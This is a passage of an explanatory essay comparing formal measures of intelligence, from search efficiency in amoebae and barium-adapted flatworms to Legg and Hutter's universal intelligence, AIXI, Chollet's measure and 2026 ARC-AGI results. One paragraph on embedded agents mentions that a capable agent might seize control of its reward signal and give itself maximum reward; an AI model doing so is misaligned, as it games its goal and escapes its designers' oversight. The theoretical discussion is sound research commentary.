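Chis-Ciure and Levin's simpler example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba about 10 µm across that crawls towards higher concentrations of the chemical cyclic AMP. They first fill in the five parts. The states are about 500 patches of the cell's surface. The operators are bursts of protein growth that push out a *pseudopod*, a temporary foot about 3 µm long, roughly every 15 seconds. The constraints include the tension at which a pseudopod stalls, and the evaluation is the energy the cell uses to cover a given distance. The horizon is the time cyclic AMP needs to diffuse across the cell, about 0.33 seconds, divided by a time step of 0.3 seconds, or about 1.

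The calculation of *K* uses hardly any of this. It concerns a cell that has to travel a distance *L* of 100 µm, or ten cell lengths. When there is no gradient to follow, the cell wanders, and researchers who tracked single cells found that its random motility *M* was 30 to 40 µm² per minute. The time that a random walker needs to cover a distance grows with the square of the distance:

*B* ≈ *L*² / *M* = 10,000 / 40 to 10,000 / 30 minutes

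This comes to between 250 and 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the gradient takes about 100 seconds, so the ratio is 150 to 200 and *K* is about 2.2 to 2.3.

The result depends on the assumptions. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common version of the formula, *L*²/2*M*, halves the blind time and gives a *K* of 1.9 to 2.0. The figure of 100 seconds is also hard to reconcile with their description of the cell. If the amoeba advanced by a pseudopod's full 3 µm every 15 seconds, it would need 500 seconds to cover 100 µm, and *K* would be about 1.5 or 1.6.

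On the other hand, *L*²/*M* may greatly underestimate how long blind search takes. It is roughly the time a random walker takes to get 100 µm from its starting point in any direction. Finding one particular place takes longer, and how much longer depends on the size of the area being searched. In a round dish 2 mm wide with a target 20 µm wide at its centre, a cell that starts 100 µm from the centre and wanders at random will take about two million seconds on average to find the target, which puts *K* at about 4.3.

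Under all these assumptions, the amoeba does much better than chance. But the ratio underlying its score is uncertain by a factor of several hundred, even for a single cell whose random movement researchers have measured.

### Flatworms that regrow their heads in barium

The other example is a search that involves no movement. *Dugesia japonica* is a flatworm that can regrow any part of its body. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, kept worms in water containing barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, the pores that let potassium in and out of cells, and so disrupts the voltage across cell membranes. Within 72 hours, about 83% of the worms lost their heads. They stayed in the barium, and after about 15 days new tissue appeared at the wound. By day 37 they had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium.

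The worms' cells had changed which genes they used, and how much. After 30 days in fresh water the worms had lost their tolerance, and barium destroyed their heads again within 24 hours, so they had not acquired a permanent genetic change.

To find out which, the researchers measured RNA, the molecule into which cells copy active genes. According to the data record of the same title at DDBJ, the DNA Data Bank of Japan, they compared untreated worms, worms that had gone without food for 35 days, and worms with barium-tolerant heads, using three batches of 25 worms for each condition. A *transcript* is one kind of RNA copy, and a single gene can produce several. Of the worm's 138,026 known transcripts, about 2,700 (1.98%) were at least twice or at most half as abundant in the tolerant heads. Many of the affected genes make channels and pumps that carry charged particles across membranes. A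 drug that blocks a family of channels called TRPM took away the acquired tolerance, so at least one such change was necessary.

Biologists find this striking because flatworms probably didn't encounter barium often enough in their evolutionary past to have a built-in response. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) makes this point and asks how cells identify which genes to adjust.

Chis-Ciure and Levin again specify the five parts. The states are the densities of different cell types and the voltages along the body, and the operators are the division, migration and specialisation of cells. The constraints include the chemical gradients that determine which end grows a head. For the evaluation, they suggest the squared difference between the worm's length-to-width ratio and the normal ratio.

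Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate a horizon of about 22,000 steps for the worm by dividing a six-hour phase in the life of a stem cell by a time step of one second. They describe the contrast with the amoeba's horizon of 1 as a ten-thousandfold expansion in predictive depth. But this calculation measures how long a process takes, not how far ahead the worm predicts. A stone that takes six hours to cool would have the same horizon, and a biologist who chose a time step of six hours would give the worm a horizon of 1. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that estimates of the horizon are educated guesses for now. Neither calculation of *K* depends on the horizon.

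For the blind cost, they suppose that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of the 2,700 transcripts, which they treat as genes. The number of ways to choose ten from 2,700 is

2,700! / (10! × 2,690!) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁷

A worm fragment contains about 100,000 stem cells, each of which divides about every 30 hours. If every stem cell tried a new combination each time it divided, they would need 5.6 × 10²² rounds to get through them all. That would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or about 190 billion billion years. The worms took 37 days, which is 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. So

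*K* = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21

Chis-Ciure and Levin regard 21 as a minimum, because cells can vary in many more ways than this count allows for. They add that *K* would be about five higher if the blind searcher had only one stem cell, but that comparison would be unfair because the worm has 100,000.

### How the flatworm's score depends on the blind searcher

For the amoeba, researchers had measured how unguided cells move. Nobody has observed a flatworm searching blindly, so its blind cost is an estimate from start to finish, and the most important input is the supposition that ten genes have to change together. Keeping the rest of the calculation the same and varying only that number gives these results:

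| Genes that must change together | *K* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 43.7 |

If two genes were enough, blind search would take about 46 days, and the worm would do hardly better than chance. The TRPM experiment indicates that at least one kind of channel matters, but the minimum number of changes that would make a worm tolerant is unknown.

The calculation also assumes that the blind searcher tries every combination before finding one that works. If exactly one combination worked, the searcher would on average find it halfway through, which would lower *K* by only 0.3. The number of working combinations matters much more. If a billion of them produced a tolerant head, which is still only one in every 5.6 billion billion, blind search would succeed about a billion times sooner, and *K* would fall by 9, to about 12.

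Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, sequenced 12 barium-adapted worms individually, whereas the 2019 study had pooled its worms. Ten of the 12 had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two may represent a second pattern. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data do not fit the idea that there are many solutions, which each animal could find for itself. This gives Chis-Ciure and Levin only limited support, because worms that all follow the same procedure would reach the same solution even if many others would have worked just as well.

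The same experiment casts doubt on the figure of 2,700. Only 132 of 39,721 genes differed between barium-adapted worms and intact ones. The discrepancy may be partly because the 2019 study did not control for the effects of regeneration itself. Worms that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water differed from intact worms in 1,853 genes. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the earlier one used heads and the later one used whole worms, in which a change limited to the head is harder to detect. But choosing ten genes from 132 gives only about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which lowers *K* to about 8.

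One could equally argue for a larger pool, because a truly blind searcher would not know which 2,700 transcripts respond to barium and would have to choose from all 138,026. That would put *K* at about 38, so Chis-Ciure and Levin's choice of the smaller pool is cautious in this respect.

The score also rises if the biologist describes the states in more detail, even though the worm does exactly the same thing. Suppose each of the ten genes could go either up or down, and only one pattern worked. There would then be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many possibilities, and *K* would rise by 3. With ten possible levels for each gene, it would rise by 10.

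Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind searcher to use the same problem space as the system, with the same constraints and costs, but their flatworm calculation doesn't meet this requirement. They described a space of cell densities and voltages, but the blind searcher draws complete sets of ten genes from a list. Drawing whole sets would make little difference if cells could swap any gene for any other, because a random walker making one swap at a time would need about as many steps as there are sets. But cells control many of their genes in groups, through shared regulators. If three regulators controlled all the changes the worm needs, a blind searcher that respected this constraint would have to get only those three right, and *K* would be at most about 3.

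Both calculations also measure cost in seconds, although the definition adds up the costs of the operators and Chis-Ciure and Levin describe *K* as a saving in physical work. Time is a fair substitute if the system and the blind searcher use energy at the same rate, which may be roughly true of a crawling amoeba. But a computer program that runs on 1,000 processors instead of one may finish 1,000 times sooner for the same total energy. This adds 3 to its *K* if cost means time, and nothing if cost means energy.

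A harder problem is that *K* does not show whether the worm searched at all. Suppose flatworm cells inherited a response to any serious disturbance of their voltage, which their ancestors could have faced without ever encountering barium. A worm that used this response would recover in the same 37 days and get the same score as one that tried many changes and kept those that helped. It would be more natural to credit evolution with most of the search if the worm used an inherited response. Kapsetaki and colleagues found almost no difference in gene activity between worms that adapted alone and worms that adapted in groups of 30, and they suggest that the response may be intrinsically encoded rather than socially coordinated. Measuring a worm's RNA destroys the worm, so researchers cannot yet follow one animal's gene activity over time to see whether it tries different changes.

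### Where comparisons are safest

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* "is only as good as the null model", meaning the assumed blind searcher. In their example, a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections, a random walk could go through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice changes the size of the space by orders of magnitude. In their view, the virtue of *K* is that researchers who use it must state such choices openly and can see how much each one matters. To the complaint that organisms obviously beat blind search and a formula adds little, they similarly reply that others can compare, test and refute a number.

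Stating the assumptions does help. Readers can recalculate the flatworm's score with three genes or a billion solutions only because Chis-Ciure and Levin stated theirs, and verbal claims about clever tissues rarely allow that. But readers still can't tell from this which assumptions are right. Reasonable assumptions put the same worm anywhere from about 0 to above 40, so the score mostly reflects the assumptions. Researchers could narrow the range with experiments. For example, they could alter small sets of genes at random in many worms and count how often this produces tolerance, which would give a measured baseline for blind search like the amoeba's.

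Much of the difficulty disappears when two systems face the same problem. If their own costs are *A*₁ and *A*₂, and the blind cost for both is *B*, then

*K*₁ − *K*₂ = log₁₀(*B* / *A*₁) − log₁₀(*B* / *A*₂) = log₁₀(*A*₂ / *A*₁)

The blind cost cancels when one score is subtracted from another on the same problem. An amoeba that covers the 100 µm in 100 seconds scores 0.3 higher than one that takes 200 seconds, whether blind search would have taken an hour or a century. Biologists could use this difference to compare a normal cell with a mutant, or two strains of flatworm in the same concentration of barium. They would still have to agree on the goal and on what counts as a cost, but not on how a blind searcher behaves.

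When two agents solve different problems, the blind-search times don't cancel out of the comparison. The flatworm's *K* is about 19 higher than the amoeba's, even though the worm's own search took about 32,000 times as long, which lowers its *K* by 4.5 relative to the amoeba's. Its lead comes entirely from the blind-search time for its problem, which is more than 10²³ times that for the amoeba's and, unlike the amoeba's, has not been measured. It would be a mistake to conclude that a flatworm is 10¹⁹ times as intelligent as an amoeba, or even that it is more intelligent.

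This is awkward for a measure whose main attraction was that it could put very different systems on one scale. When two systems face the same problem, *K* gives the same ranking as measuring their time or energy use, and adds only a zero point that shows how far both are from chance. The more recent *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin also co-wrote, treats cognition as a matter of degree too. But it compares cells, machines and hybrids of the two along several organisational and informational dimensions instead of giving each a single score.

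## Intelligence as an agent's success across many environments

Search efficiency, *K*, scores a system on one problem at a time, and scores on different problems are hard to compare. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) instead score an agent on every problem that a computer could generate, using a formula that fixes in advance how much each problem counts. They defended the formula at length in *Universal Intelligence* the following year.

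### Actions, observations and rewards

To define precisely what it means to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter have the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then the agent takes an action. In one of their examples, the environment can send "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 or "hot" with 0.3, which would suit a thermostat. A policy can use the whole history of observations, rewards and actions to choose the next action, though a thermostat's policy uses only the latest reading.

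Their Two Coins Game shows why the history matters. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and an agent that keeps count will soon start guessing two.

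The agent learns its goal from the reward. A built-in goal would limit each agent to a single task, and explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs and most machines. Animal trainers use food for the same purpose. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the drawback that a low score can mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never understood it.

An agent's total also depends on how one weighs early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 each and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 cycles and leads from then on. AI researchers usually handle this by shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on an adjustable factor, so they admit only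 environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance of early and late rewards. The *value* *V* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there.

### Why simple environments weigh more

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment a computer program could simulate. These environments can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter argue that this leaves out little of importance, because no known law of physics requires anything a computer could not simulate. The set is infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same weight, because equal weights above zero would add up to infinity.

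They therefore give each environment *μ* a weight that depends on its description length, ℓ(*μ*). This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on some fixed general-purpose computer, which they call the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description because a short program can print it, whereas most irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The weight is 2^(−ℓ(*μ*)), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of a policy *π* is the weighted sum of its values:

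Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all computable environments *μ*

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

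An agent can reason well in this way and still do badly in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first 12 notes, "yes" wins the note. A sensible player therefore says "yes" to the 13th and is shot, while a player too dull to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. But environments in which the pattern continues have shorter descriptions and so carry more weight, which means the sensible player does better across all environments.

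The weighting also avoids an objection based on the *no free lunch* theorems. These show that no search method does better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems, which seems to make general intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use.

As a toy example of the sum, suppose three environments have description lengths of 2, 4 and 6 bits, and so weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. A specialist earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

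- Specialist: 1/4 × 1 = 0.25
- Generalist: (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) × 0.6 ≈ 0.197

The specialist scores higher than the generalist, which is surprising for a measure of general ability. The specialist's one environment has 76% of the total weight, so the generalist would have to earn more than 0.76 in every environment to beat it.

Specialising earns an agent a high score only if the environment is very simple. Chess has little weight because its rules take a longer program to specify, and Deep Blue does badly at everything else, so Legg and Hutter expect it to score very low. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They rank this learner below a similar one that also remembers the previous step and can therefore succeed in a game that rewards alternating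 between two actions.

An agent that also looks two steps ahead ranks higher again. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In the first cycle, resting at the bottom earns a reward of 1/32 and climbing earns nothing, but an agent that climbs will slide down in the second cycle and earn 1/4. Like the dog that won't move away from the bone to get around the fence, an agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by accident. An agent therefore scores higher on Υ if it can escape from a local minimum, an ability central to Levin's definition, even though the formula contains no distances.

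A large part of the case for the agent-based view is that one formula covers learning, memory and foresight without referring to any species or mechanism. The formula also distinguishes solving one problem from being able to solve many, which *K* does not.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The policy with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter described before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI scores highest because they derived Υ from his theory.

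AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and uses the weights 2^(−ℓ(*μ*)) as the initial probabilities. After each observation and reward, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers every future that could follow each action, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

The coin game is a small example of the method. Suppose there are only two hypotheses: that the coins are fair, which takes 2 bits to describe, and that both coins have two heads, which takes 5 bits. The initial odds are 8 to 1 in favour of fair coins. Guessing one head has an expected reward of 8/9 × 1/2 ≈ 0.44, and guessing two has 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 ≈ 0.33, so the agent guesses one. Then two heads come up. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. Guessing two now has an expected reward of 0.5 and guessing one has 0.33, so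 the agent switches to two. If a tail appears later, the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero and the agent goes back to guessing one.

In this game the agent sees the coins whatever it guesses, but in most environments it has to try an action to find out what happens. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is likely to bring enough reward later, and it stops when it is sure enough of its surroundings. They also explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent can beat its weighted average over all environments, though another agent can beat it in a particular one.

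### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on description lengths, which depend on the reference machine, much as the length of a text depends on its language. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so changing the machine changes each description length by no more than the length of a translator. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between two simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. But a weight halves with each bit added to the description length, so a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

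In the toy case, changing description lengths by 2 bits is enough to reverse the ranking without any change to the agents. If the description lengths on another machine are 4, 2 and 6 bits, the specialist's environment has a weight of 1/16 and the specialist scores 0.0625. The generalist still scores 0.197, because it earns the same reward in every environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can bring the score of any policy a computer can carry out as close to the maximum as one likes. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it, a condition they call "hell". On a machine that gives this environment a short enough description, it has nearly all the weight in the score, so even an agent that always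 does nothing can score close to the maximum.

The same construction can make AIXI perform badly, because its initial beliefs also come from a reference machine. Suppose AIXI starts out believing that the environment with the hell is 100 times as likely as all the ordinary possibilities together. It then expects a reward of less than 0.01 if it departs from the policy, so it follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more that way. It never discovers its mistake, because the environment with the hell looks normal to an agent that never departs. Leike and Hutter call such a set of beliefs a *dogmatic prior*. In a task that rewards predicting the next bit of a sequence, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that is right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

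Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. So if two agents ever earn different rewards, each beats the other in some environment, and either can rank higher, depending on the weights. They conclude that universal intelligence, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective". *K* is less vulnerable to such choices, because two systems that face the same problem keep their order however many resources blind search uses.

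Defenders usually reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree, and hope their results will help researchers find a natural machine, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory criterion for one. Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation doesn't produce stable ratings. Researchers could instead accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard. This rule may not exclude much either, since Leike and Hutter's figures imply that a dogmatic machine like the one above would need only 7 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The translator in the other direction must be longer if the favoured policy is complicated, but it can be short if the policy is to do nothing.

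A contributor to the forum discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* argues that no beliefs a person would accept as their own could favour one universe so strongly that they prevented reasonable exploration. This seems right as advice to someone building an agent. But using it to defend Υ means giving up much of the objectivity that Legg and Hutter claimed for their measure, because someone has to judge which weights are reasonable.

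A third reply is to change the agent. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that explores more, and whose average reward approaches the best available from its current position, whichever reference machine is used. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where even the best available reward is low. Changing the agent also doesn't change how the score is calculated.

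The theorems prove that absurd reference machines exist, but not that the machines people would choose in practice would rank real agents very differently. If several common programming languages gave the same ranking, the measure would be useful in practice even without a proof. At present, though, anyone who reports a value of Υ also has to justify their choice of reference machine.

### A score that nobody can compute

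No program can calculate description lengths in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for some environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and a co-author admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that Υ is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the true value without knowing how close it is. Building a test from Υ is therefore not straightforward.

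Legg and Hutter compare their definition of intelligence to the definition of a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so researchers run many statistical tests instead. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. The comparison is fair, but it only helps if there are tests that approximate their definition of intelligence well.

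One could test an agent by running it in randomly generated environments and weighting each result by the length of the program that defines the environment. To make the weights computable, Legg and Hutter suggest counting a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does this for a narrower kind of problem. People taking it continue sequences whose complexity has been calculated. The sequence *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*, while *c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d* has a complexity of 14 and continues with *d*. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the rest, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. But test-takers only have to predict, and their answers don't affect what comes next.

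### The appeal to Occam's razor

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. In nature, they point out, simple and complex things exist together, as when elementary particles make up molecules and galaxies, and cells make up mammals. They accept that simplicity can help a machine learning algorithm to generalise from its data, but this justification doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

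The charge of vagueness is only partly right. Description length is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, but what counts as simple can depend on that choice. The second charge is harder to answer, because Legg and Hutter justify the razor mainly by saying that people generally consider it rational and that intelligence tests reward it. That may be enough to describe what we mean by intelligence, but it doesn't show that an agent with a high score would do well in our world.

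Giving less weight to environments with longer programs has a partial mathematical justification. If the weights have a finite total, only finitely many can exceed any given size, and there are only finitely many programs of each length. All sufficiently long programs must therefore have very small weights. But this doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall, and the first billion environments could still be weighted in any order.

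Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. A decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. They acknowledge that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions. This is a serious problem in Legg and Hutter's setting, because Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that the first step would discard no policies. Without weighting the environments or considering fewer of them, one cannot say that any agent is more intelligent than any other.

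### Agents that are part of their environment

In the agent–environment loop, the agent and its environment affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. For example, a robot drains its battery by computing, and a fall can break its computer. In the loop, computation uses no resources and nothing can damage the agent.

The reward raises a similar problem. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They avoid this problem by making the reward part of the environment, and suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system. In a physical machine, however, the reward is a signal in a circuit, which a capable agent might gain access to.

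AIXI also faces a mathematical obstacle, because all of its hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot consider the possibility that it is part of its environment, or that the environment contains another AIXI. It could learn that low rewards tend to follow certain actions, but none of its hypotheses correctly describes a world that contains it. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed both gaps in 2025, with a version of the theory in which agents are embedded in their environment, which can include other universal agents. Earlier work included frameworks such as *reflective oracles*, which let idealised agents reason about one another.

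This work makes the theory more consistent, but the theory still starts with an agent. That makes it less useful for describing a developing tissue, where biologists disagree about whether there is an agent and where it ends.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed another agent-based measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data or by building knowledge of the task into the program. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it needs. In outline, for each task in some range, the system's score is

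(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over the range. Suppose that two programs start with 90 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same new game. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 910, the totals are 100 and 1,000, and the first program scores ten times as high.

Chollet measures these quantities by description length, so his measure, like Legg and Hutter's, is incomputable and depends on the reference machine. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, treats it as a descendant of theirs and objects that both measures attribute to software results that depend partly on the machine running it.

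The two measures differ on whether efficiency is part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Fast learning raises an agent's score on their measure, Υ, because an agent that learns sooner usually earns more reward. But Υ does not increase if the agent started with less knowledge. An agent that begins with a perfect table of what to do scores as high as one that works it all out. On Chollet's measure, the table counts as prior knowledge and lowers the score. Chollet's measure is closer to what people mean when they call a child quick, though an employer would be more interested in Legg and Hutter's. *K* also accounts for efficiency, dividing by the effort spent on the search, but it ignores what the system knew beforehand.

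### The ARC tests in late 2026

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, meant to reward learning over stored knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. This makes it much closer to Legg and Hutter's loop, except that people designed the games instead of drawing them from all computable environments.

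AI systems have now largely solved the grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released on December 4. Four teams in its annual competition scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. In the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, the winner scored 72.56%.

Commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 vary greatly with the *harness*, the program that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. That harness carries forward notes the model selects. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with a different interface, called a provider adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,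 scored 100% with an adapter.

Other models show similar gaps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when the harness kept its previous reasoning and condensed older material. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing the model inside a larger agent system called AVO.

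These gaps are a problem for an agent-based definition because the score depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, GPT-6 Astra has no single score. If it includes the harness, some of the credit belongs to the harness's designers. On Chollet's measure, the harness counts as prior knowledge to the extent that its designers tailored it to these games. Letting a model keep its own reasoning hardly seems like knowledge of a particular game, since people do the same in every task, so the higher scores seem to be the better guide to what these models can do.

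A high ARC score is not the same as a high score on Chollet's measure. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots results against cost per task, and the organisers argue that true intelligence requires solving problems efficiently. But the dollar cost of running a model leaves out most of what Chollet divides by, including everything the model learned from its training data. The puzzles are new to the model, which rules out simple memorisation, but nobody has a good way to measure how much of its existing knowledge is relevant to them.

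### The score as an idealised scale

Nobody can compute Υ, but *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with a team mostly from Google DeepMind, uses it to organise ideas about intelligence. The paper discusses how AI might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to be roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would have to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. For such a group, the paper suggests imagining tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

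Genewein and colleagues place both levels on a continuum of Legg–Hutter scores, with AIXI as the upper limit. This supports their claims that there is room above human intelligence, since people presumably score well below AIXI, and that progress has no natural stopping point along the way. They add that programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, although the simplest of these programs need rapidly growing resources for each further gain.

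They also say that their use of the score "is not literal". They never calculate it for any system, and they suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of present or future human interest. Even in principle, it would be unfair to compare AIXI, which starts with no data and learns as it goes, with a model that has already trained on much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues say that one should either compare AIXI with the model's untrained design and training method, or give AIXI the same data first.

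In practice, they define their two working levels by human performance. Legg and Hutter devised the score to define intelligence without using people as the standard, but nobody can compute the score, so it needs some reference points, and human performance is what we have available.

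## The range from homeostatic regulation to counterfactual reasoning

Scores such as *K* and Υ measure how well a system does, but not which abilities it uses. Researchers who compare cells with people often arrange systems by those abilities instead. The range starts with homeostasis, in which a system corrects an error after it has occurred. Allostasis is further along, and involves acting before a disturbance arrives, as when a person buys food before getting hungry. The range ends with counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would happen, or would have happened, under an action not taken. The main dispute is whether some point on the range separates systems with cognition or intelligence from those without it.

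### The ordering of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour in a series of divisions. They first separated active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour can be purposeful or random. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, and behaviour that uses feedback may or may not involve prediction.

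A snake that strikes at a frog has a purpose, but it uses no feedback if it gets no new information about the frog after the strike begins. An amoeba that follows a chemical to its source does use feedback, though nothing suggests that it extrapolates the source's path. A cat chasing a mouse does extrapolate, because it runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions into orders by how much extrapolation they require. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals in being able to make high-order predictions.

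The essay's interest in prediction grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which Pickering describes as a device that used tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Such a device extrapolates one path without working out what would happen if the gun fired at a different aircraft or held its fire. The 1943 ordering has no separate place for the ability to consider such alternatives.

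### The size of a system's goals

Levin orders systems by their *cognitive light cone*, the size in space and time of the largest goal each can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from it could reach. Pezzulo and Levin describe a bacterium's cone as the local concentration of sugar. A person can store sugar to bake a cake, or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond their own life. The cells of an axolotl, a salamander that regrows lost limbs, fall in between. Each cell's own goals cover micrometres and minutes, but together they rebuild a whole limb.

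Pezzulo and Levin's cone has dimensions besides space and time, including the complexity of the goals and the variety of means available. These dimensions need not grow together. A honeybee, for example, may navigate over long distances but have little grasp of the distant past or future. Cones can also shrink. Pezzulo and Levin interpret cancer as a breakdown of coordination in the body that leaves the affected cells still pursuing goals, but only local ones.

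The spatial size of a goal is, alone, a poor guide to sophistication. Power stations across continental Europe adjust their output to keep the grid's frequency near 50 Hz, a goal that covers a continent, yet the basic control loop resembles a thermostat's. Adding more dimensions to the cone deals with this case, but the cone then no longer ranks all systems in a single order.

The size of the cone also depends on whether a system must be able to achieve a goal or only pursue it. Chis-Ciure and Levin define the cone by the goal state that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. By that standard, the person who works on food prices has a much smaller cone, because nobody has found a reliable way to keep prices stable for a century.

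### Three imaginary bacteria

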